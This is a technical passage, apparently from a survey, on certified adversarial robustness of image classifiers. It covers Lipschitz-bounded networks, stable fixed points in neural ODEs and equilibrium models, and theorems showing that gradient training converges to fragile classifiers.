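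Dividing the scores by a temperature of 0.1 inside the loss raises the probability to 0.80 without changing the certificate. The loss can also include a minimum margin, a constant subtracted from the correct class's score during training. Prach and Lampert combined the two methods in 2022, and Brau and colleagues attribute higher certified accuracy at large radii to the temperature.

The loss of accuracy on clean images depends on the data set. On Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing), Ehrhardt and colleagues trained a non-expansive network and an ordinary residual network, and both labelled 88% to 89% of clean images correctly. They expect a larger loss of accuracy on other data. On CIFAR-10, where ordinary residual networks reach well over 90%, bounded networks have done much worse. The first three rows below come from Meunier and colleagues, and the last two from the comparison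 in *LipNeXt* (2026). AOL, Prach and Lampert's design, rescales each weight matrix so that its norm cannot exceed 1.

| CIFAR-10 network | Clean accuracy (%) | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cayley | 74.6 | 61.4 | 46.4 | 32.1 |
| SOC, 20 layers | 78.0 | 62.7 | 46.0 | 30.3 |
| CPL, largest | 78.5 | 64.4 | 48.0 | 33.0 |
| AOL, large | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 |
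| SLL, largest | 73.3 | 64.8 | 55.7 | 47.1 |

The largest CPL network had the best clean accuracy of the five. AOL's clean accuracy was about seven percentage points lower, but it certified 16 points more images at the largest budget. Widening CPL's layers and increasing the number of convolutional layers from 20 to 120 raised certified accuracy at 36/255 only from 62.3% to 64.4%, and made each training epoch more than seven times as long. On CIFAR-100, the largest CPL network reached 47.8% clean accuracy and 33.4% certified accuracy at 36/255, slightly below SOC.

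Meunier and colleagues also attacked their networks with ten steps of PGD. Under this attack, CPL's accuracy was around ten percentage points higher than SOC's at the larger budgets, a much wider gap than in certified accuracy. Meunier and colleagues suggest that CPL's true Lipschitz constant is below 1, which would make its certificates too pessimistic. The layer's formula supports this. At the maximum step, a direction in which $W$ stretches by $s$ is multiplied by $1 - 2s^2/\|W\|_2^2$ when all units are active, so the layer preserves length only in directions where $s$ is zero or equal to $\|W\|_2$. Orthogonal layers such as Cayley and SOC preserve length in every direction.

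Newer designs have returned to orthogonal matrices. Each layer of *LipNeXt* multiplies the channels by an orthogonal matrix, shifts some of them across the image, and multiplies by the transpose. The optimiser moves the matrix along the set of orthogonal matrices, so it needs no correction afterwards, and the design scales to a billion parameters. *LipNeXt* claims the best results in its comparison on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, except that AOL certifies more CIFAR-10 images at 108/255. The *LipNeXt* networks for CIFAR-10 therefore certify more than 64.8% of images at 36/255 and 56.4% at 72/255, but less than 49.0% at 108/255.

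Tiny-ImageNet, with 200 classes, remains much harder. BRONet (2025), which builds orthogonal matrices from reflections, labelled 41.2% of clean images correctly and certified 29.0%, 19.0% and 12.1% at the same three budgets. *LipNeXt* reports higher figures for its own networks.

For perturbations bounded in Euclidean norm, the main alternative to these networks is randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a majority vote. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) describes both approaches as the current state of the art. Smoothing works with any base classifier, but its certificates hold only with high probability and each requires many evaluations of the network. A Lipschitz certificate requires only one evaluation, provided that every layer has a known Lipschitz bound. Standard attention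 layers have no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs, because they multiply the input by weights that depend on the input. Replacements with a finite constant exist, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

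## Networks that settle at fixed points, and when those points are robust

A Lipschitz bound limits how far a perturbation can move a network's output, while a stable fixed point can remove the perturbation altogether. For example, part of a network might act as a flow with one stable fixed point for each class. If a picture of a cat starts in the basin of the cat point, a slightly perturbed copy starts in the same basin and ends at the same point, so the last layer receives the same input for both pictures. Kang, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *Stable Neural ODE with Lyapunov-Stable Equilibrium Points for Defending Against Adversarial Attacks*, compare the effect to a noise filter.

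The argument holds if the flow runs forever and the perturbation is arbitrarily small. But real networks stop at a fixed time, and attackers can use perturbations up to a fixed size.

### What a robust fixed point requires

Let $h$ be the feature extractor, the ordinary layers that turn an image $x$ into a starting state $h(x)$. A flow carries this state forward until time $T$, and a last layer reads off the label. Let $z^*$ be the fixed point for the correct class. The argument needs four conditions:

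- $z^*$ is stable.
- Its basin contains $h(x')$ for every image $x'$ within $\varepsilon$ of $x$.
- By time $T$, the flow brings all these states close enough to $z^*$ for the last layer to give the correct label.
- Differences between states do not grow too much on the way.

The earlier example $\dot z = z - z^3$ shows why stability, basin and arrival time all matter. The fixed point at 0 is unstable, so even the smallest perturbation sends a state from there to $1$ or $-1$. The fixed point at 1 is stable, but a state that starts at 0.05 still ends at $-1$ instead if a perturbation moves its start to $-0.05$. Suppose the last layer predicts class A only for final states above 0.5. The state that starts at 0.05 reaches only 0.135 by time 1 and does not pass 0.5 until about time 2.4, so a network with $T = 1$ mislabels it even though it is in the correct basin. A threshold at 0, where the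 two basins meet, would avoid this error.

The basin condition is harder to meet than it looks, because the attack budget limits the change in pixels, while the basin is a region of feature space. If the feature extractor magnifies differences by a factor of 20, a Euclidean change of 0.5 to the image can move the starting state by 10.

Growth on the way is easy to overlook, because the usual test for stability uses only the eigenvalues of the Jacobian at the fixed point. Take again the linear system $\dot z = Az$ whose eigenvalues are both $-1$:

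$$A = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 10 \\ 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad e^{At} = e^{-t}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 10t \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The matrix $e^{At}$ carries a difference from time 0 to time $t$, so a difference of $(0,1)$ becomes $e^{-t}(10t, 1)$, with length $e^{-t}\sqrt{1+100t^2}$.

| Time | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Length of the difference | 1 | 3.09 | 3.70 | 2.71 | 1.49 | 0.73 | 0.34 |

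The second coordinate drives the first ten times as strongly as the first decays, so the first shrinks only once the second has decayed enough. A neural ODE that stops at time 1 stops almost exactly when the difference is largest. The difference returns to its original length only at about time 3.6.

A longer integration time solves the problem for a linear system. In a nonlinear system, the linear description holds only near the fixed point. If it holds within a distance of 1, a difference of $(0, 0.3)$ grows to a length of 1.1, leaves that range, and is not guaranteed to return. This growth does no harm if every perturbed state reaches the fixed point by time $T$. It matters because designers usually check the eigenvalues, which don't determine the size of the basin or the time of arrival.

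### One fixed point is too few, and several have borders

A contracting flow meets all four conditions for every starting state, given enough time. But it has at most one fixed point, because contraction shrinks the distance between any two states, and the distance between two fixed points would stay constant.

If the image enters only as the starting state, a contracting flow erases the differences between classes, as in Haber and Ruthotto's example. Under $\dot z = -z$, the states of a cat and a dog that start 10 apart are 0.067 apart at time 5. A perturbation of size 1 shrinks to 0.0067 in the same time, so the ratio of class distance to perturbation is still 10 to 1, and the network is no more robust. Luo, Zou and Huang (2025) object in *Learning Aligned Stability in Neural ODEs Reconciling Accuracy with Robustness* that earlier designs shrink the margins between classes in this way by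 forcing every state towards a single point.

A network with several fixed points can keep the classes apart, but nearby states on opposite sides of a basin boundary must separate. Under $\dot z = z - z^3$, trajectories that start at $0.01$ and $-0.01$ end near $1$ and $-1$, so the gap between them grows about a hundredfold. At the boundary, small differences grow by a factor of $e^T$, which is about 148 for $T = 5$ and grows without bound as $T$ increases. A network that settles completely at separate class points therefore has no finite Lipschitz constant, and the margin certificate does not apply to it.

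A network that settles at fixed points can still be robust if the borders between their basins of attraction are far from the images. States that start near a border also take longer to reach a fixed point. For example, the system dx/dt = x − x³ has stable fixed points at −1 and 1 and a border at 0. A state that starts at 0.5 passes 0.9 at about time 1.3, while one that starts at 0.01 passes it at about time 5.3.

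### SODEF: a stable point near each training image

Kang and colleagues call their design SODEF. It places a small neural ODE between a feature extractor and the last layer, and trains the flow so that the features of clean images lie close to stable fixed points. Write $z_0 = h(x)$ for the features, $f$ for the right-hand side of the differential equation and $J$ for its Jacobian at $z_0$. The loss for one image is

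$$\ell + \alpha_1\|f(z_0)\|_2 + \alpha_2 \exp\Big(\sum_i J_{ii}\Big) + \alpha_3 \exp\Big(\sum_i \Big(\sum_{j\ne i}|J_{ij}| - |J_{ii}|\Big)\Big).$$

The $\alpha_1$ term makes the state almost stationary at $z_0$, but it is not enough on its own. Kang and colleagues point out that TisODE, an earlier design with a similar term, could satisfy that term with $f = 0$ everywhere, in which case every perturbation passes through the flow unchanged.

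The other two terms are meant to make the fixed point stable. If every diagonal entry of a matrix is negative and larger in absolute value than the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row, all the eigenvalues have negative real parts. Checking this condition takes much less computation than finding the eigenvalues. Kang and colleagues use the condition for stability, but it also guarantees that $\mu_\infty(J) < 0$, so in the linear approximation the largest entry, in absolute value, of the difference between two states shrinks from the start. The matrix $A$ above fails the condition because its first row has a 10 next to the diagonal entry of $-1$.

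However, the loss adds up the rows before it penalises them. For

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} -5 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

the two sums are $-4$ and $-6$, so the penalties are only $e^{-4}$ and $e^{-6}$ before weighting, although differences in the second coordinate grow. A low training loss is therefore no proof that the fixed points are stable.

Not every possible feature vector can be a stable fixed point, because if $f$ is zero throughout an open region, its Jacobian and the Jacobian's eigenvalues are zero there too. Kang and colleagues prove that a suitable $f$ exists for any finite set of features. For a continuous distribution of features, they prove only that, under mild conditions, some $f$ has an arbitrarily small average speed $\|f(z_0)\|$, satisfies the conditions on the Jacobian on average, and has at least one stable fixed point among the features of each class. The theorem gives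 no lower bound on the size of the basins and no guarantee that training finds such an $f$.

To keep the classes apart, Kang and colleagues fix the last layer in advance. Its weight vectors $v_1, \dots, v_k$, one per class, have length 1 and point in directions as different as possible. If no two of them have an inner product above $a$, then

$$0 \le \Big\|\sum_i v_i\Big\|_2^2 \le k + k(k-1)\,a,$$

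so $a$ is at least $-1/(k-1)$. For ten classes the best arrangement has an angle of about 96 degrees between any two vectors. This determines where the flow should deliver each class, but it does not determine where the basins meet.

Luo and colleagues object that SODEF pulls each perturbed image back to the features of its own clean version, which is more than a classifier needs. A perturbed image of a cat may settle at the features of a different cat and still be classified correctly. They prefer to shape one basin of attraction for each class.

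### Basins shaped by Zubov's equation

A theorem by Zubov describes a basin exactly with a single function $W$ of the state. $W$ is 0 at the fixed point, lies between 0 and 1 in the rest of the basin and approaches 1 at its border. Along every trajectory in the basin it satisfies

$$\dot W = -\Phi\,(1 - W),$$

where $\Phi$ is positive except at the fixed point. For example, the flow $\dot z = -z + z^3$ has a stable fixed point at 0, whose basin is the interval from $-1$ to $1$. With $W = z^2$,

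$$\dot W = 2z(-z + z^3) = -2z^2(1 - z^2),$$

which is Zubov's equation with $\Phi = 2z^2$, and $W < 1$ holds exactly in the basin.

Luo and colleagues train the flow and these functions together in Zubov-Net. Each class $i$ has a fixed point $c_i$, chosen in advance with the same spread of directions as in SODEF, and a function $W_i = 1 - e^{-V_i}$, where $V_i$ is a convex neural network that is zero at $c_i$. The predicted class is the one with the smallest $W_i$ at the final state. In principle, this removes the mismatch between basin and threshold in the example above. A state that starts in the correct basin has $W_y < 1$ from the start, and $W_y$ only falls after that, so the state doesn't have to reach $c_y$ by time $T$.

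Training combines three losses. The consistency loss is the squared error in Zubov's equation. Luo and colleagues evaluate it along the trajectories of clean images and at nearby states where the error is larger. They find these nearby states with five steps of projected gradient ascent, much as a PGD attack finds an adversarial image. The classification loss lowers $W_y$ for the correct class relative to the others. The separation loss raises the other classes' functions at points on the border of one class's region.

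If the consistency loss is exactly zero, the network is robust within a radius of

$$\frac{1 - W_y(h(x))}{L_h L_W},$$

where $L_h$ and $L_W$ are the Lipschitz constants of the extractor and of $W_y$. An image that moves by less than this changes $W_y$ by less than $1 - W_y$. Its state therefore starts inside the basin, and from there it cannot leave.

But the assumption of zero loss fails for this construction. The function $W_i = 1 - e^{-V_i}$ reaches 1 only where $V_i$ is infinite, and a trained network's $V_i$ is finite everywhere. The region where $W_i < 1$ is therefore the whole state space for every class, and Zubov's equation cannot hold for two classes at once because no state flows to two fixed points. The border used in training is a level of $W_i$ below 1. The method may still shape the basins well, but the radius does not certify robustness.

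Convex functions also limit the shape of each region. Luo and colleagues defend using them with a bound on the probability that randomly placed points of one class all lie outside the convex hull of another class. The bound is strong only if the state has very many entries. With 512 entries, 5,000 points in one class and 45,000 in the others, as in the CIFAR-10 training set, the guaranteed probability is practically zero. But a trained extractor can arrange the features far better than chance, so the bound is little help in judging whether the regions fit in practice.

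### LyaNet: the image drives the equation

The need for several basins disappears if each image has its own differential equation. Jimenez Rodriguez, Ames and Yue (2022), in *LyaNet*, start every image from the same state and let the image change the direction of motion:

$$\dot z = f(z, x, t), \qquad z(0) = 0.$$

Let $V(z)$ be the classification loss that the last layer would incur at state $z$. Training penalises any state and time at which this loss does not fall fast enough:

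$$\max\big\{0,\ \nabla V(z)^\top f(z,x,t) + \kappa V(z)\big\}.$$

The term $\nabla V^\top f$ is the rate at which $V$ changes along the flow. If the penalty is zero everywhere, then $\dot V \le -\kappa V$, so $V(t) \le e^{-\kappa t}V(0)$. The $\kappa$ used in training therefore limits how long $V$ can take to fall to a given level. If the last layer gives ten classes equal probability at the start, then $V(0) = \log 10 \approx 2.30$. The predicted label is guaranteed to be correct once $V$ is below $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, because the correct class then has a probability above one half. A $\kappa$ of just over 1.2 guarantees that $V$ reaches this level by time 1.

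Cross-entropy never reaches zero at finite scores, so the theory subtracts a small constant from the loss and treats any negative result as zero. The state can then settle anywhere the loss is below that constant.

A perturbed image changes $f$. If a perturbation of size $\varepsilon$ can add at most $L\varepsilon$ to the rate of change of the loss, then $\dot V \le -\kappa V + L\varepsilon$, which gives

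$$V(1) \le e^{-\kappa}V(0) + \frac{L\varepsilon}{\kappa}\big(1 - e^{-\kappa}\big).$$

The label cannot change as long as the right side is below $\log 2$. Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues prove essentially this result as a robustness theorem. For $\kappa = 3$ and the same starting loss, the condition holds for $L\varepsilon$ up to about 1.8, so at a budget of 8/255 per pixel value, $L$ can be as high as 58.

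A defender needs a small ratio $L/\kappa$, meaning a flow that heads quickly for the correct class without depending much on small details of the image. Speeding up the flow does not reduce this ratio, because running it ten times faster multiplies both $\kappa$ and $L$ by ten. Only the first term on the right then gets much smaller.

The guarantee requires a zero penalty at every state that the perturbed trajectory can visit, but training only makes the average penalty over sampled states small. For states with 100 entries, Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues found 500 samples enough to estimate this average reliably, but the average can be close to zero while a few states violate the condition badly. For very large states, they sample only along the trajectories of the training images, at discrete times, and a perturbed image's trajectory may leave these. The guarantee also covers only images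 for which the penalty is zero, and the theorem does not extend it from training images to new ones.

### FI-ODE: checking the whole border

The state can keep moving and still give a correct label, as long as it stays in the region where the correct class has the highest score. Control engineers call a region forward invariant if no trajectory that enters it ever leaves. In *FI-ODE*, Huang, Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues (2022) train neural ODEs to have such regions, mainly to control a balancing vehicle but also to classify images.

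For classification, the state $z$ is a list of $n$ probabilities that add up to 1. The distance from certainty is

$$V_y(z) = 1 - \big(z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i\big),$$

which is 0 if the network is certain of class $y$ and 1 on the border of its region. The image again drives the flow, and every image starts from equal probabilities. That state lies on the border of all the regions, so the initial direction of motion already decides the class.

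The region is forward invariant for every perturbed image within $\varepsilon$ if, at each state on its border,

$$\nabla V_y(z)^\top f(z, x) \le -\varepsilon\, L_V L_f .$$

Here $L_V$ is the Lipschitz constant of $V_y$, and $L_f$ is that of $f$ with respect to the image. A perturbation changes $f$ by at most $L_f\varepsilon$ and the left side by at most $L_V L_f\varepsilon$, so $V_y$ still does not rise and the state cannot cross the border. Huang and colleagues use orthogonal layers, which give $L_f = 1$, and $L_V$ is $\sqrt2$. At a Euclidean budget of 0.141, $V_y$ must therefore fall at a rate of at least 0.20 everywhere on the border. The condition does not depend on a basin or an arrival time, and it does not restrict how the state moves inside the region.

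Training uses a penalty like LyaNet's, at first on states from the whole set of probabilities and later only on states in the correct region. Huang and colleagues stress that zero penalty on a finite sample is not a certificate, so they check the condition on a grid that comes within $1/N$ of every border state in each coordinate. Because $f$ also has a Lipschitz constant of 1 with respect to the state, it differs by at most $\sqrt n/N$ between a border state and the nearest grid point. If the condition holds at the grid points by a large enough margin, it holds on the whole border.

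The drawback is the number of grid points required. For ten classes the border has eight dimensions, so halving the spacing takes roughly 256 times as many points. For a hundred classes it has 98 dimensions, which makes such a grid infeasible. Huang and colleagues leave higher-dimensional states to future work.

### How far the fixed point of an equilibrium model moves

In a deep equilibrium model, too, the image drives the system, so robustness depends on how far the fixed point $z^* = f(z^*, x)$ moves when the image changes. Let $L_z$ and $L_x$ be the Lipschitz constants of $f$ with respect to the state and the image, with $L_z < 1$. For two images $x$ and $x'$ with fixed points $z$ and $z'$,

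$$\|z - z'\| \le \|f(z,x) - f(z',x)\| + \|f(z',x) - f(z',x')\| \le L_z\|z - z'\| + L_x\|x - x'\|,$$

and therefore

$$\|z - z'\| \le \frac{L_x}{1 - L_z}\,\|x - x'\|.$$

With $L_x = 1$, the factor is 2 for $L_z = 0.5$ and 10 for $L_z = 0.9$. Both models settle at a unique fixed point from any starting state, but an attacker may be able to move the second model's fixed point five times as far. If the last layer has norm 1 and an image has a margin of 0.5, the certified Euclidean radius is 0.177 for the first model and 0.035 for the second.

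The same quantity $1 - L_z$ governs the speed of convergence. Simple iteration reduces the error a hundredfold in at most 7 steps if $L_z = 0.5$ and at most 44 if $L_z = 0.9$. Slow convergence therefore suggests that the guarantee is weak, though the fixed point may be less sensitive than the bound allows.

For the scalar layer $f(z,x) = 0.9z + x$, the fixed point is $10x$ and the bound is exact. For $f(z,x) = -0.9z + x$, the fixed point is $x/1.9$, yet the bound is still 10. The Lipschitz constant ignores the sign of the feedback. Jafarpour, Davydov and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Implicit Networks via Non-Euclidean Contractions*, replace $L_z$ with the one-sided Lipschitz constant, an upper bound $\nu$ on the logarithmic norm of $\partial f/\partial z$ at every state. They prove that the fixed point exists and is unique if $\nu < 1$, and that it moves by at most

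$$\frac{L_x}{1 - \nu}\,\|x - x'\|.$$

With negative feedback of $-0.9$, $\nu$ is $-0.9$ and the factor is 0.53, which is exact.

The condition also covers layers for which simple iteration diverges. For $f(z,x) = -5z + x$, the fixed point $x/6$ is unique and changes by only a sixth of any change in $x$, but each iteration multiplies the error by $-5$. Moving only part of the way at each step, $z \leftarrow (1-\alpha)z + \alpha f(z,x)$, multiplies the error by $1 - 6\alpha$ instead. With $\alpha = 0.1$, each step shrinks the error to 40% of its previous size, and with $\alpha = 1/6$, the iteration reaches the fixed point in one step.

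### Monotone and Lipschitz-bounded equilibrium networks

Without such a condition, an equilibrium model may have no fixed point, or several, for some images. *Abstract Interpretation of Fixpoint Iterators with Applications to Neural Networks* (2021) calls this a major drawback. If there are several fixed points, the label can depend on the solver and its starting state, and a certificate for one solver may not hold for another.

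Winston and Kolter removed the problem in *Monotone operator equilibrium networks* (2020). Their model is

$$z = \sigma(Wz + Ux + b),$$

and they choose $W$ so that the smallest eigenvalue of $I - \tfrac12(W + W^\top)$ is at least a positive number $m$. This guarantees a unique fixed point if the slope of the activation $\sigma$ stays between 0 and 1, as it does for ReLU.

The proof also gives a bound on robustness. Let $\Delta x$ and $\Delta z$ be the differences between two images and between their fixed points. The differences before the activation are $\Delta v = W\Delta z + U\Delta x$. The limits on the slope mean that $\Delta z^\top(\Delta v - \Delta z) \ge 0$, and substituting $\Delta v$ gives

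$$m\|\Delta z\|_2^2 \le \Delta z^\top(I - W)\Delta z \le \Delta z^\top U\,\Delta x \le \|U\|_2\,\|\Delta z\|_2\,\|\Delta x\|_2 .$$

The fixed point therefore moves by at most $\|U\|_2/m$ times the change in the image. If the images are the same, $\Delta z$ must be zero, so each image has only one fixed point.

The condition holds automatically during training if the weights are built as $W = (1-m)I - V^\top V - S$, where $V$ is any matrix and $S$ is any matrix with $S^\top = -S$. Winston and Kolter find the fixed point by operator splitting, which alternates between a step for the linear part and a step for the activation. According to *Quantization Robustness of Monotone Operator Equilibrium Networks* (2026), such methods converge linearly when $m > 0$, so each step shrinks the error by at least a constant factor.

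Revay, Wang and Manchester (2020), in *Lipschitz-Bounded Equilibrium Networks*, showed that a weaker condition is enough for a unique fixed point. There only has to be some diagonal matrix $\Lambda$ with positive entries for which $2\Lambda - \Lambda W - W^\top\Lambda$ has only positive eigenvalues. With $\Lambda = I$ this is the condition of Winston and Kolter. Other choices of $\Lambda$ measure some units on a different scale and admit many more weight matrices, such as

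$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 10 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

This $W$ fails with $\Lambda = I$ but passes if the second diagonal entry of $\Lambda$ is more than 25 times the first. Revay and colleagues treat the model as the resting point of $\dot z = -z + \sigma(Wz + Ux + b)$. With both units active, the Jacobian of this flow is the matrix $A$ that made a difference grow 3.7 times. Transient growth does not affect an equilibrium model that runs until it settles, but the strong one-way connection also makes the fixed point sensitive to the input. If $U$ is the identity, the fixed point for positive inputs is $(x_1 + 10x_2,\ x_2)$, so a small change in $x_2$ moves it about ten times as far, even though the model has a unique, stable fixed point for every image.

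Revay and colleagues therefore add the desired Lipschitz constant $\gamma$ to the condition. If $W_o$ is the matrix of the last layer and

$$2\Lambda - \Lambda W - W^\top\Lambda - \tfrac1\gamma W_o^\top W_o - \tfrac1\gamma \Lambda UU^\top\Lambda$$

has only positive eigenvalues, the scores change by at most $\gamma$ times the Euclidean change in the image. For a single hidden unit with weights $w$, $u$ and $w_o$, the best choice of $\Lambda$ turns this into $\gamma > |u\,w_o|/(1-w)$. With $u = w_o = 1$, a weight of 0.5 needs a $\gamma$ above 2 and a weight of 0.9 needs one above 10, the same factors as before.

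Imposing such a matrix condition used to make training much slower, almost 50 times slower in earlier work on ordinary networks that Revay and colleagues cite. They avoid this slowdown with a formula that turns freely chosen matrices into weights that satisfy the condition for a given $\gamma$, so they can train with ordinary gradient descent. In small image experiments, the largest stretch their attacks found was close to $\gamma$, so the bound was not very loose.

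### Contraction measured by the largest change

A Euclidean bound can still be uninformative about attacks that change every pixel slightly. On CIFAR-10, an attack with the usual budget of 8/255 per pixel value can change a score with a Euclidean Lipschitz constant of 1 by as much as 1.74. For this reason, Jafarpour and colleagues design equilibrium models around the ℓ∞ norm, which measures a vector's largest absolute entry.

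In this norm the condition for a unique fixed point is simple. It is enough that every row of $W$ satisfies

$$W_{ii} + \sum_{j \ne i}|W_{ij}| < 1 .$$

The activation slopes multiply each row of $W$ by a number between 0 and 1, so a row sum below 1 stays below 1. A large negative weight from a unit to itself lowers its row sum, which leaves room for stronger connections to other units.

Let $s$ be the largest of the row sums, or 0 if they are all negative. Each entry of the fixed point then changes by at most $\|U\|_\infty/(1-s)$ times the largest pixel change. Jafarpour and colleagues add a Lipschitz bound of this kind to the training loss to favour models whose fixed points move little.

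As with $\Lambda$, rescaling the units lets more weight matrices pass the row test. The matrix whose only nonzero entry is 10 fails as it stands, but passes if the first unit is measured on a scale more than ten times as coarse as the second. Rescaling also loosens the bound. With $U$ equal to the identity, the best scale, a factor of 20, guarantees that the first unit changes by at most 40 times the largest pixel change, while the true maximum is 11 times.

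## Ordinary training as a flow, and why it can end at fragile classifiers

Non-expansive layers and stable fixed points restrict what a network can compute, but some fragility may come from training rather than architecture. Sometimes a plain ReLU network can represent a robust classifier, yet ordinary training on unperturbed data leads to a fragile one. Theorems about random networks cannot explain this because training changes the weights, so explaining it requires working out where the training flow takes them.

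### The direction of the weights

The simplest setting has two classes, labelled $+1$ and $-1$, and a network with a single output $\Phi(\theta; x)$ whose sign is the predicted label. Gradient flow lowers the exponential loss $\sum_i e^{-y_i\Phi(\theta;x_i)}$ or the logistic loss, which is almost the same for large correct outputs. Neither loss reaches zero, so even after every training point is classified correctly, the weights keep growing and never settle at a fixed point.

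Their direction $\theta/\|\theta\|$ can still converge. In a homogeneous network the direction alone determines the labels, because scaling all the weights only scales the output:

$$\Phi(\alpha\theta; x) = \alpha^L\,\Phi(\theta; x) \quad \text{for all } \alpha > 0.$$

A two-layer ReLU network with biases in its hidden layer is homogeneous with $L = 2$.

Under the exponential loss, the flow is

$$\dot\theta = \sum_i e^{-y_i\Phi(\theta;x_i)}\, y_i \nabla_\theta \Phi(\theta; x_i).$$

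A training point with a correct output of size 5 has $e^5 \approx 148$ times the weight of one with an output of size 10, so late in training the flow mostly raises the smallest outputs. Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, proved that once the loss is low enough, a smoothed version of the normalised margin, $\min_i y_i\Phi(\theta;x_i)/\|\theta\|^L$, keeps rising. Ji and Telgarsky proved in *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning* (2020) that the direction of the weights converges. Together, these results show that the limit is a KKT point of the problem

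$$\min_\theta \tfrac12\|\theta\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_i\Phi(\theta; x_i) \ge 1 \ \text{ for all } i,$$

which asks for the shortest weight vector that gives every training point a correct output of at least 1. KKT points, named after Karush, Kuhn and Tucker, satisfy the first-order conditions for a constrained optimum. In this problem,

$$\theta = \sum_i \lambda_i\, y_i \nabla_\theta\Phi(\theta; x_i), \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0,$$

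where $\lambda_i$ is zero unless point $i$ has an output of exactly 1 in size. A KKT point need not be even a local optimum, so the flow does not necessarily find the largest margin.

### A large margin in weight space

For a linear classifier $w^\top x$, this tendency is good for robustness because the normalised margin, $y_i w^\top x_i/\|w\|_2$, is the distance from $x_i$ to the decision boundary. Lyu and Li suggested that longer training might make networks more robust for a similar reason.

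In a network with a hidden layer, the two quantities can diverge. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) gives an example with $d$ training points in $d$ dimensions, $x_i = \sqrt d\, e_i$, where $e_i$ is the unit vector along axis $i$. Half the points belong to each class. One network has a hidden unit for each point, with input weights $2x_j/d$ and bias $-1$. A second also has a hidden unit for each point, but with weights $x_j/d and no biases. A third has only one hidden unit per class, whose weights are the sum of $x_j/d$ over that class. All three networks give every training point an output of exactly $+1$ or $-1$.

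The table below compares the three networks for $d = 100$. The middle column gives the smallest $\|\theta\|^2$ obtainable by rescaling the two layers against each other, which doesn't change the output. The last column gives the length of the shortest perturbation of a training point that brings the output to zero.

| Network | Squared length of the weights | Shortest perturbation |
| --- | --- | --- |
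| One unit per point, with biases | 204 | 5.0 |
| One unit per point, no biases | 20 | 1.4 |
| One unit per class, no biases | 2.8 | 1.0 |

The less robust network has the larger margin in weight space. In the first network, the bias keeps a unit off until the input has moved 5 units towards that unit's own point, so a small perturbation affects only one unit. But the biases also make the weight vector much longer, which reduces the margin. Without biases, every training point lies on the edge of the active regions of the other units. A perturbation that moves slightly towards all 50 points of the opposite class then switches on 50 units at once, and their small contributions add up.

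### Robust networks that the flow does not find

Vardi and colleagues proved that this happens at every KKT point for suitable data. They take $m$ training points of length $\sqrt d$, with at least a fraction $c$ of them in each class. If no two points have an inner product larger than $p$ in absolute value, and

$$m \le \frac{d+1}{3(p+1)},$$

then a single vector $z$, proportional to $\sum_i y_i x_i$, flips the label of every training point when added with the appropriate sign. Its length is at most of order $\sqrt{d/(c^2m)}$. Yet some two-layer ReLU network with $m$ hidden units classifies all the points correctly and withstands any perturbation up to a length of order $\sqrt d$. The fragility holds for any number of hidden units and any initial weights, as long as training reaches zero loss. The same $z$ also works against every network that the flow could converge to, which may help explain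 why attacks often transfer between networks.

The limit on $m$ is so low that the 100 orthogonal points above exceed it. For $d = 100$ and $p = 0$, it allows only 33. Random points have larger inner products, so their limit grows only roughly as $\sqrt d$. Vardi and colleagues also prove a version in which the limit applies only to the points with the smallest outputs. Their experiments used random points with random labels, up to $d^{1.5}$ of them in as many as 1,000 dimensions. A single perturbation, much shorter than $\sqrt d$, flipped the classification of every point whose output was within 10% of the smallest, and these points made up at least 92% of the data. Networks with 100 to 8,000 hidden units were about equally fragile.

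*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) shows that networks can also be fragile on new points, for data in $k$ clusters. The cluster centres $\mu_j$ have length $\sqrt d$ and are nearly orthogonal, each cluster belongs to one class, and each point is its centre plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma \le 1$ in every coordinate. With at least $k\ln^2 d$ training points, every KKT point classifies new data almost perfectly, but a single perturbation of length at most of order $\sqrt{d/(c^2k)}$ flips almost all new points, where $c$ here is the smallest share of clusters in either class. Some network with $k$ hidden units is also accurate and withstands perturbations of length up to $\sqrt d/8$.

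A nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training point, is robust on tightly clustered data of this kind, so the data alone don't explain the fragility.

The theorem allows large training sets, but its condition on the clusters is strict at realistic sizes. With $d = 10{,}000$ and 100 exactly orthogonal centres, $\sigma$ must be below about 0.0024. A typical point is then within 0.24 of its centre, while the centres are 141 apart. Frei and colleagues did not try to make the constants small, and the condition becomes easier to meet as $d$ grows with $k$ fixed.

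### Summing the cluster centres

A simple classifier shows where the factor of $\sqrt k$ comes from. Suppose the $k$ centres are exactly orthogonal and half of them belong to each class. The classifier adds up the centres with their signs and predicts the sign of

$$u^\top x, \qquad u = \sum_{j=1}^k y_j\mu_j .$$

At a positive centre the score is $\mu_j^\top\mu_j = d$, because the other centres contribute nothing. The vector $u$ has length $\sqrt{kd}$, so the distance to the boundary is

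$$\frac{d}{\sqrt{kd}} = \sqrt{\frac dk}.$$

A classifier that picks the nearest centre has its boundary halfway between centres of opposite classes. These centres are $\sqrt{2d}$ apart, so each is $\sqrt{d/2}$ from the boundary. No classifier that labels all the centres correctly can put its boundary farther than this from every centre. For $d = 10{,}000$ and $k = 100$, the two distances are 10 and about 71.

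At a positive centre, the shortest perturbation that fools the summing classifier is $-\tfrac1k u$. It subtracts 1% of each positive centre and adds 1% of each negative one, and each of these hundred changes lowers the score by 1% of its original value. The perturbed point is still much closer to its own centre (distance 10) than to any other (about 140).

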